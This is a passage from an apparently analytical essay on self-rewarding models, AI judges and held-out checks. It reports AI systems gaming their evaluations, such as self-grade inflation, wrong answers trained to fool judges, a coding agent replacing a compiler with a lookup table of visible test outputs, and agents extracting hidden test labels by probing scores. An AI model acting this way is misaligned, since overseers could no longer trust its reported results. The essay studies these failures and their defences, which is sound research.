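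*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment in which models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may be due more to that model's ability than to its independence. The study is small, and some of its records lack the models' raw output.

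A system that reviews its own work with the same model is presumably near the bottom of the table. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by one judge stopped helping after three to five, because the remaining errors were consistent. Using a different model as the judge only partly avoids favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

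The best objection to the third premise is that an author can often find a fault on a second look. Codex found the rounding error in Ju's program after its own tests had missed it, so an author and a reviewer that share a model don't necessarily share every oversight. But that audit could check the program's output against the correct neighbours, found by brute-force search. When an objective is missing a term, there is no similar correct answer to check it against. None of these experiments tested for the error that matters most here, which is models leaving out the same things when they write objectives.

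### Whether anything outside intervenes

People chose the arrangement described in the fourth premise, and they can choose a different one. SAGA's molecules, for example, went to a laboratory. Something outside the system would also probably intervene at some point, since a company has customers who leave, staff who overhear complaints and accounts that eventually show a loss.

But the intervention may come late, or may depend on a signal that the search has already spoiled. The help-desk agent removed the complaint link, which was the company's quickest way to learn that something was wrong. Neth points out that even attentive observers may struggle to tell whether the true goal is rising or falling, since the effects can be delayed or hidden by other causes. In a recession, for example, the company would blame falling sales on the economy rather than the help desk. So the premise can be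 false in the long run but still hold for long enough to matter. It is also the easiest of the four to make false on purpose, and the argument fails without it even if the other three hold.

### Human authors have blind spots too

One objection to this argument is that people also write bad objectives, and that an AI may know the subject better. People designed the five hacked proxies that Skalse and colleagues cite, and Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on most tasks. AI judges can also be about as reliable as people. In Peng and colleagues' test, the best AI judge scored 94.7 on research reports, while the human labels averaged 94.5 before the final corrections. On coding, the best judge scored 89.4 and the human labels 90.5.

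A more accurate formula can improve the result more than an independent second opinion. In the best-of-1,000 model, the winner's expected goal value is 3.24 ÷ √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. A person's formula with σ = 1 gives 2.29, and averaging it with an independent reviewer's score would raise this to 2.65. An AI-written formula with no reviewer would match that at σ = 0.71 and reach 2.90 at σ = 0.5. An AI author whose errors are about 30% smaller than the person's therefore makes up for the missing reviewer, at least when errors are normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors the comparison could differ, because a single large error can determine the winner.

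People's errors may be less alike than AI models' errors, which would make it easier to find an independent human reviewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the questions may not have been comparable. Any sensible forecasters will also err in the same direction when something surprising happens. The difference between people and models is probably real but smaller than those numbers suggest.

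Having an AI write a reward formula changes the circumstances in which people might catch a fault, though it doesn't make the formula itself worse. One change is the number of formulas to check. Eureka could write 400 reward functions for a single task, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 33 hours to read them all.

The speed of optimisation also matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep an incomplete proxy useful by periodically replacing it with one based on whatever matters most at the time. The proof assumes that the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between interventions. An agent that writes a formula and optimises it overnight gives nobody a chance to intervene. The agent could revise the formula, but only according to its own understanding of what matters.

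People can read the formula, which helps somewhat. But they notice a bad term more easily than a missing one, and the help-desk formula looks reasonable.

Finally, when an AI writes the formula, there may be nobody who knows what it was supposed to mean. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares objectives to employment contracts, which can't cover every situation. People fill the gaps with knowledge from outside the contract, such as customs, laws and what the other side evidently wanted. A human author can fill gaps in a formula the same way, so researchers on inverse reward design treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. A manager who had subtracted complaints from the score would know that they stood for unhappy customers, and would see that removing the link defeated the purpose. When the agent wrote the formula, the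 company knew it wanted a better help desk, but nobody there had decided what the complaints term was for.

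## Models trained on their own verdicts

The help-desk agent could have trained itself without a formula, by drafting several replies to each customer, judging which was best, and learning to write more like that one. The model's own judgement would then have been the objective, and people would have had no formula to read.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues popularised this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They worried that human feedback might limit a model to human ability, and that a separate, frozen reward model can't improve along with the model it trains. So they had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and grade them, and trained it to prefer the answers it had graded higher. After three rounds it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by another language model. It had also become a better judge. According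 to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the method did poorly on mathematics. Much of the later research uses mathematics anyway, because known answers let researchers check the model's verdicts.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest verdict is a majority vote, which gives a reward of 1 only to answers that match the most common one. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but in ten attempts the model answers 12 six times, 15 three times and 20 once. Training compares each reward with the average, which is 0.6. Each 12 therefore counts as 0.4 better than average and each 15 as 0.6 worse, so the model becomes more likely to answer 12.

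He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one update can go. If the training penalises departures from the current model with strength β, the probability p of the majority answer can rise at most to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, four full updates raise the probability of the wrong majority answer from 60% to 96% and lower that of the correct answer, 15, from 30% to 3%. If 15 had been the majority answer at 60%, the same updates would have raised the model's accuracy to 96%.

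Average accuracy can therefore improve while the model gets worse at some questions. Suppose the majority answer is right on 70 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 30. The model's attempts are correct 60% of the time on the first group and 30% of the time on the second, so its average accuracy is 51%. Once training has made the model always give the majority answer, its accuracy is 70%, but it now gets those 30 questions wrong every time. A vote among many attempts by the original model would also have scored about 70%, so in this example training only makes a single attempt as accurate as a vote.

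When two answers are about equally common, luck has a large effect. If the model gives the correct answer 55% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote of ten attempts goes to the wrong answer 38% of the time, with ties broken at random. Each such loss makes the next more likely. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the chance that the runner-up eventually wins. In the simplest case, with small training steps, it is about

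P(Z > g ÷ (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, g is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, η is the step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. Smaller steps favour the leader because more votes take place before either answer pulls ahead. In a real network, the answers also share parameters, so training against a third answer can drag one of the two leaders down with it.

Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions and called a question decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on some of the question sets for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in those sets switched to another answer.

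### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. Peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, it matched the accuracy from training with correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model.

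The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the maximum reward because the reward depends only on whether the attempts agree. This failure is worse than the one in the example, where the answer 12 took over only one question.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with correct answers, and used it to decide when to stop. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough to find it.
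- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* is less encouraging about fixed labels: in its tests they were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the update that correct answers would have produced.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the votes were most lopsided. The model went through these three times without collapsing, and choosing them required no correct answers.

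He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse by tuning four settings for each of five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. The models eventually got worse under nearly every combination, and the most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of an answer led to very short answers, while rewarding low uncertainty about the next word led to repetitive padding.

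Another version of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that taking 16 or more samples per question generally sped up the collapse, even though a larger vote is less noisy. One reward, self-certainty, stayed stable at every sample size but hardly improved the model.

The number of questions mattered more. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. A likely reason is that a model can settle a few questions one at a time, after which all its attempts agree and the reward no longer changes its behaviour. When new questions keep arriving, training continues to reward agreement, and the easiest way to achieve it is to give every question the same answer. He and colleagues therefore recommend the method for adapting a model to a small set of questions that it is about to answer. The benefit may be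 modest even then, since Shafayat and colleagues found that such training did only slightly better than a simple vote among the original model's answers.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

The example with 12 and 15 treats each question separately, but a training step combines many questions and changes parameters they all share. In the experiments of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

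Wrong votes on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes push them in a common direction. The researchers tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. After random changes to 20% of the labels, the estimated cosine was still about 1. Changing the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29. When the rule changed 31% of the labels, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. The harm depends on whether the errors are alike, as it does when a second model reviews the first one's work.

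This way of correcting errors also worked on new problems. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems, about three times as many as expected by chance. On a standard set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

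The runs were also short. They covered 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 when it peaked. The models and settings differed, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but the experiment may have ended before a collapse could start. The cancellation would probably not prevent a collapse in which the model gives every question the same answer, because that is an extreme case of similar errors.

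### Confident mistakes

A vote does the most damage when the model is confidently wrong. In the example, it gives full reward to the six wrong answers of 12 and none to the three correct answers of 15, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the votes, so a 12 gets 0.6 and a 15 gets 0.3. This lowers the average error from 0.9 to 0.58. But if the counts for 12 and 15 had been swapped, the vote's rewards would all have been right, while the softer rule would still have had an average error of 0.34.

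*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) measures three properties of such rewards: how large the errors are, whether they reward wrong answers too much or correct ones too little, and how closely the rewards follow the model's own opinion. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic, using true rewards corrupted in different ways. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers too much did more damage than rewarding correct ones too little. Too small a reward for a correct answer only weakens an update in the right direction, whereas too large a reward for a wrong answer adds an update in a wrong direction. When models rewarded themselves, the errors grew during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers too much.

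Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), normally trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools their answers. The reward for an answer is

(1 − α) × (its share of the pooled answers) + α × (1 if it won the vote, otherwise 0),

where α is the pair's combined confidence in the winning answer. If the copies disagree, α falls, so the vote counts for less and training uses fewer of the winning answers. At the end, the software merges the copies into one model.

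The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with each kind of reward and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of the votes | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
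| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER achieved most of the gain available from training with correct answers, without using any. But every self-rewarding method, including RLER, lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would be correct. The models gave the answers they already favoured more reliably, but lost some correct answers they used to find occasionally. RLER also can't detect a mistake that both copies make with confidence, and copies of one model presumably start with many of the same mistakes.

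### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, make the theoretical case for self-rewarding. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. They assume that the model can represent the ideal result of each update. They also assume that, on every question and in every round, its favourite answer has a probability of at least c and leads the runner-up by at least a margin m in log-probability. After T rounds with n training examples each, the share of questions on which the favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

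(1 ÷ (mδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the probability the original model gives its most likely answer, so a model that spreads its probability over many answers has a large κ. The term with κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting point.

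The theorem, though, guarantees confidence, not correctness. A model that answers 12 to every question with complete confidence satisfies its conclusion, so the collapses don't violate the guarantee. He and colleagues prove a similar result for majority votes. If the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1. They consider this good only where the model's initial preference is correct.

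Repetition also improves the bound less than Fu and colleagues suggest. Since c is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, no favourite answer of the original model has a probability below c, so κ can't exceed 1/c. The term with κ is therefore never larger than the 1/√c beside it, even after a single round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. The theorem is still a useful account of how self-rewarding makes a model more decisive. Whether that helps depends on how often the model's favourite answers are right, which only outside evidence can establish.

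### Models that grade themselves

The theorem doesn't cover a model that states a grade for its work, because the reward is then the grade and not a probability. Africa and Ting studied this case. Their formal condition for wireheading is that one available action always produces the full reward of 1, while honest work produces at most r on average, with r below 1. A model that sets its own reward meets this condition. Suppose a reward one step later counts for γ times as much as an immediate one. Inflating the grade every time is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing honest work once and inflating the grade from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so inflation is better whatever the value of γ. The proof shows which policy is best under such a reward, but training may not find it.

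The study trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one version, the models graded themselves, and the grade was their reward. In another, they graded themselves with the same prompt, but the reward came from an external score. A control version used the external score without self-grading.

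Inflation was greatest for summaries, where the grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. For film reviews, the excess was only about 0.20 even when the grades determined the reward. Llama's self-awarded reward for summaries approached 1 while its external score was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn the task while inflating its grades.

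Overconfidence probably doesn't account for all of the 0.55. The external score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so good summaries that use other words score low. The difference between the two versions, 0.37, is a better estimate of the reward's effect. Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate it. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway if it understood that people would use them to decide whether to deploy it. Their experiment used two fairly small models and can't test that.

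### Wrong answers that convince the judge

A model can also raise its scores by changing its answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer each school mathematics problem four times and judge every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou suppressed the model's usual step-by-step reasoning when it answered. Zhou checked the results on 1,319 test problems against correct answers that were not used in judging or training.

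After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. In a comparison run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same. The judge's overstatement stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so the inflation came from using the judge's verdict as the reward.

The new mistakes also convinced judges that had played no part in the training.

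| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 47%. These figures come from the most favourable of three runs, and the panel's average after training was 65%. The results were worse when the panel was used as the reward. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% to accepting 85%. Training had evidently produced mistakes that language models in general tend to overlook.

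Such inflation isn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

Zhou also derives a limit on how far the pass rate can exceed accuracy. If a is the accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f,

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a.

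The judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. In this form the bound is arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close the gap comes to the limit. Zhou calculated the limits below from each model's accuracy before training, which also assumes that training doesn't lower it.

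| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |

The model that could reason had a small gap mainly because it made few mistakes. Its judge still accepted more than half of those mistakes, so a small gap doesn't mean the judge is reliable.

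### Answering before judging

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject the candidate's answer when unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the candidate's answer only if they matched. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate's answer throughout.

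A judge that scores an answer it is shown responds largely to how plausible the answer looks, and the training had selected for plausible answers. If a judge must commit to its own answer first, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge that Zhou had only told to recompute accepted 71.9% of them, so its verdict must have depended on the answer it was shown. The limit gives little protection if the judge and the model tend to fail on the same problems, because the judge's error rate on those problems will be high.

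The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou used a version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. With Gemma as the model and Qwen3-4B as the judge, none of the three runs showed inflation, although one of them had shown none with the ordinary judge either.

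The remedy would often work less well in practice than it did in the main experiment. The same Qwen model solved about 20% of the problems when answering and 93% when judging, presumably because it could reason only as a judge. Judges rarely have such an advantage over the models they judge.

Programming problems were harder for the judges. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou selected the ones that a judge preferred. When the same model was the judge, selecting from 16 programs rather than picking one at random raised the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Having the judge commit to its own solution before judging reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. It increased the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59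 to 0.64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The remedy is therefore weakest on problems that a model can't yet solve, where self-training would help most.

It also needs answers that a program can compare, but two good replies to the same customer may have hardly a sentence in common. The help-desk agent could write its own reply before reading the one it must judge, but it would then have to decide whether the two were equally good.

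## Held-out checks

The company could also find out whether the replies work by phoning 50 customers a week later and asking if their problems had gone away. These calls would be a *held-out check*, a measurement of the result that the search never saw and could not optimise. A good one meets three conditions:

1. The search has no access to it. If the agent knew which 50 customers would get a call, it could write careful replies to them and send stock replies to everyone else.
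2. Its errors are independent of the objective's errors. If the callers asked only how quickly the reply had arrived, stock replies would do well on the calls for the same reason they do well on the score.
3. People consult it rarely. If the company made the calls for each of a hundred versions of the agent and kept the version with the best result, it would in effect be searching for a good result on the calls.

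The answer key in Zhou's experiment and the laboratory tests of SAGA's molecules came close to meeting all three. Using a check too often is the easiest way to spoil it by accident, because this can happen even if nobody leaks anything.

### Luck on a reused check

Suppose a search produces 100 programs that each answer 70% of questions correctly, and a developer compares them on the same 500 held-out questions. One program's score has a standard deviation of

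√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points.

The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best program will score about 70 + 2.51 × 2.05, or 75%. The five-point improvement doesn't exist, and on 500 new questions the winner would score about 70% again. The winner's expected score depends on the number of programs and the number of questions:

| Programs compared | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | 50,000 questions |
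|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 72.1% | 70.7% |

Comparing 1,000 programs on 5,000 questions inflates the winner's score less than comparing ten programs on 500, so people can reuse a large check more often. The table assumes that the programs fail on different questions. Variants of one program mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so luck raises the best score less. If their answers had a correlation of 0.8, the best of 100 would score about 72%.

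The inflation can be much worse when earlier results influence what the search tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working on pure noise. They gave each of 20,000 data points a random label and 10,000 random attributes, then split the points equally into training and held-out sets. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a small threshold in each, then let the 500 strongest vote on the label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set.

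About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the analyst's test by luck. Each one favours the correct label in the held-out set by only about 0.015 standard deviations. The sum of their votes has a mean of 7.6 and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. If the sum is normally distributed, it favours the correct label 63% of the time.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they were close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out value with added noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

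With a held-out set of n items, the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of those queries that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n². In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the held-out set. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies this theory to language models that search for programs, with the search loop in the analyst's place. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, do something similar for agents that repeatedly rewrite themselves. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which rewrite it has adopted, if any, and never reveals a score. If each round offers K candidates and p earlier rounds led to an adoption, then at round t the agent can have seen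 only

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

different histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE demands evidence strong enough to allow for all of them.

The required evidence therefore grows as the search goes on. Suppose a search uses 10,000 test items, eight candidates per round, an overall error rate of 5%, and rewrites that change the outcome on a tenth of the items. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a true improvement has to be about 1.2 percentage points for REUSE to detect it reliably in the first round, and about 3.1 points at round 100, after five adoptions. In their 200-round experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods adopted were not real improvements, compared with none for REUSE. The stricter rule had very little effect on final performance, as REUSE's final systems came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

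Reusing a held-out set often does less damage in practice than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets and told them only whether each new model beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The restriction also limits how far the measured accuracy can be from the true accuracy. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, which is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the accuracy measured on 5,000 examples is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy.

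The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in this setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used.

### Visible and hidden tests

Thresholdout and REUSE protect against luck, but they don't help if the check measures the wrong thing. A hidden set of questions just like the visible ones can leave out everything they leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses hidden tests of a different kind.

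SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which mostly exercise one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, so a correct program should pass both suites. The benchmark measures

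gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Most agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores with each of three search methods. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and the 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length is only a rough guide, with an R² of 0.21. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one.

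The most blatant case involved a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

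Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The difficulty of the hidden tests may explain a little of the gap. If each feature works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a test that combines three will pass about 94% of the time. That accounts for a gap of four points, far less than 43. The gap doesn't measure intent, though, because an honest programmer of modest ability could also pass the visible tests with code that fails in combination.

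Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on an SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. During development, Claude and its supervisors had relied on a suite of over 900 valid programs, which could not have revealed this fault.

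An earlier version of this work, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, studied agents that try to improve existing code. On KernelBench, the agents saw how fast a small GPU program, or *kernel*, ran by itself. A hidden test measured how fast a whole model trained with that kernel installed. In 73.8% of these optimisations, the kernel ran faster but the model did not train faster. On ten ALE-Bench problems, on tasks such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw their scores on a limited set of test cases. In 46.8% of these optimisations, the visible score improved but the score on the full set did not.

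Some of the kernel cases may have been useless rather than deceptive. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, which measurement noise can easily hide.

Longer searches made the problem worse, with the figure for kernels rising from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. The abstract calls this figure the rate of reward hacking, while the results section describes it as the gap between success on the visible task and success on the real one. Under either definition, the later steps improved the visible score more than training speed.

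The researchers also had agents review their own search history for signs of reward hacking. When agents did this after each new best visible score, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. An agent's self-review is therefore a poor substitute for hidden tests.

### Choosing agents by a private score

A private score can also become a target if people use it often enough to choose between agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding another layer of checks. Its system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Each version works on a range of machine-learning and programming tasks, using a public score to guide its search. AIDE² then scores the agent's chosen solutions on private data and keeps a rewrite only if its average score beats the previous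 best. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by using more resources.

The private score is a held-out check on the solutions, but AIDE² optimises it when choosing agents. During an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. Some of that increase may be luck, as with the best of 100 programs.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. Three covered work similar to the selection tasks, and the fourth, weather forecasting, was new. The final agent matched or beat a human-built agent on all four. An intermediate version did better than the final one on two of them, so the private score did not always rank the best agents correctly.

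They also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task AIDE² had not used for selection. The original agent hacked in 55% of the 38 test cases (21), the final agent in 32% (12) and the human-built agent in 39% (15). The fall from 21 to 12 is reasonably good evidence of a change, though cases that share a kernel are not fully independent. The difference of three cases is too small to show that the final agent hacks less than the human-built one.

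The cause of the fall is unclear. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the score, which might discourage some hacking by itself. The agent also contains a patch for a hidden scoring script that used to crash whenever one test case failed. The patch was helpful, but because the agent can change how the hidden scorer runs, the two aren't fully separate.

Weco AI, the company behind both AIDE² and SpecBench, sells research agents of this kind, and the human-built agent is its own product. The outside benchmarks make the comparison more credible, but a replication by another group would be stronger evidence.

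### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has run two studies in which Claude agents did safety research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training data. The agents' score was

performance gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (best case − weak teacher),

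where each term is a test result and the best case is the strong model trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means the result is as good as with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Agents also extracted labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose. A cap on submissions suppressed these tricks only when it was set at about ten over hundreds of hours of research, because agents rationed their submissions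 under looser caps.

Telling the agents only whether a score had improved wouldn't have stopped them from extracting labels, since they needed no other information. Adding noise to the score, as Thresholdout does, should make extraction much harder, because a single answer changes the score by less than the noise does.

Applying the methods to other subjects was a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. The researchers allowed changes to the methods' settings for the new subjects, but not to the methods themselves.

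At production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, the agents' work yielded a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says that this test used the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the method that scored 0.97 would have performed.

Testing on unseen data also failed to expose some shortcuts. On the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so a method could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on test problems from a different source, which had the same weakness as the problems used in the search.

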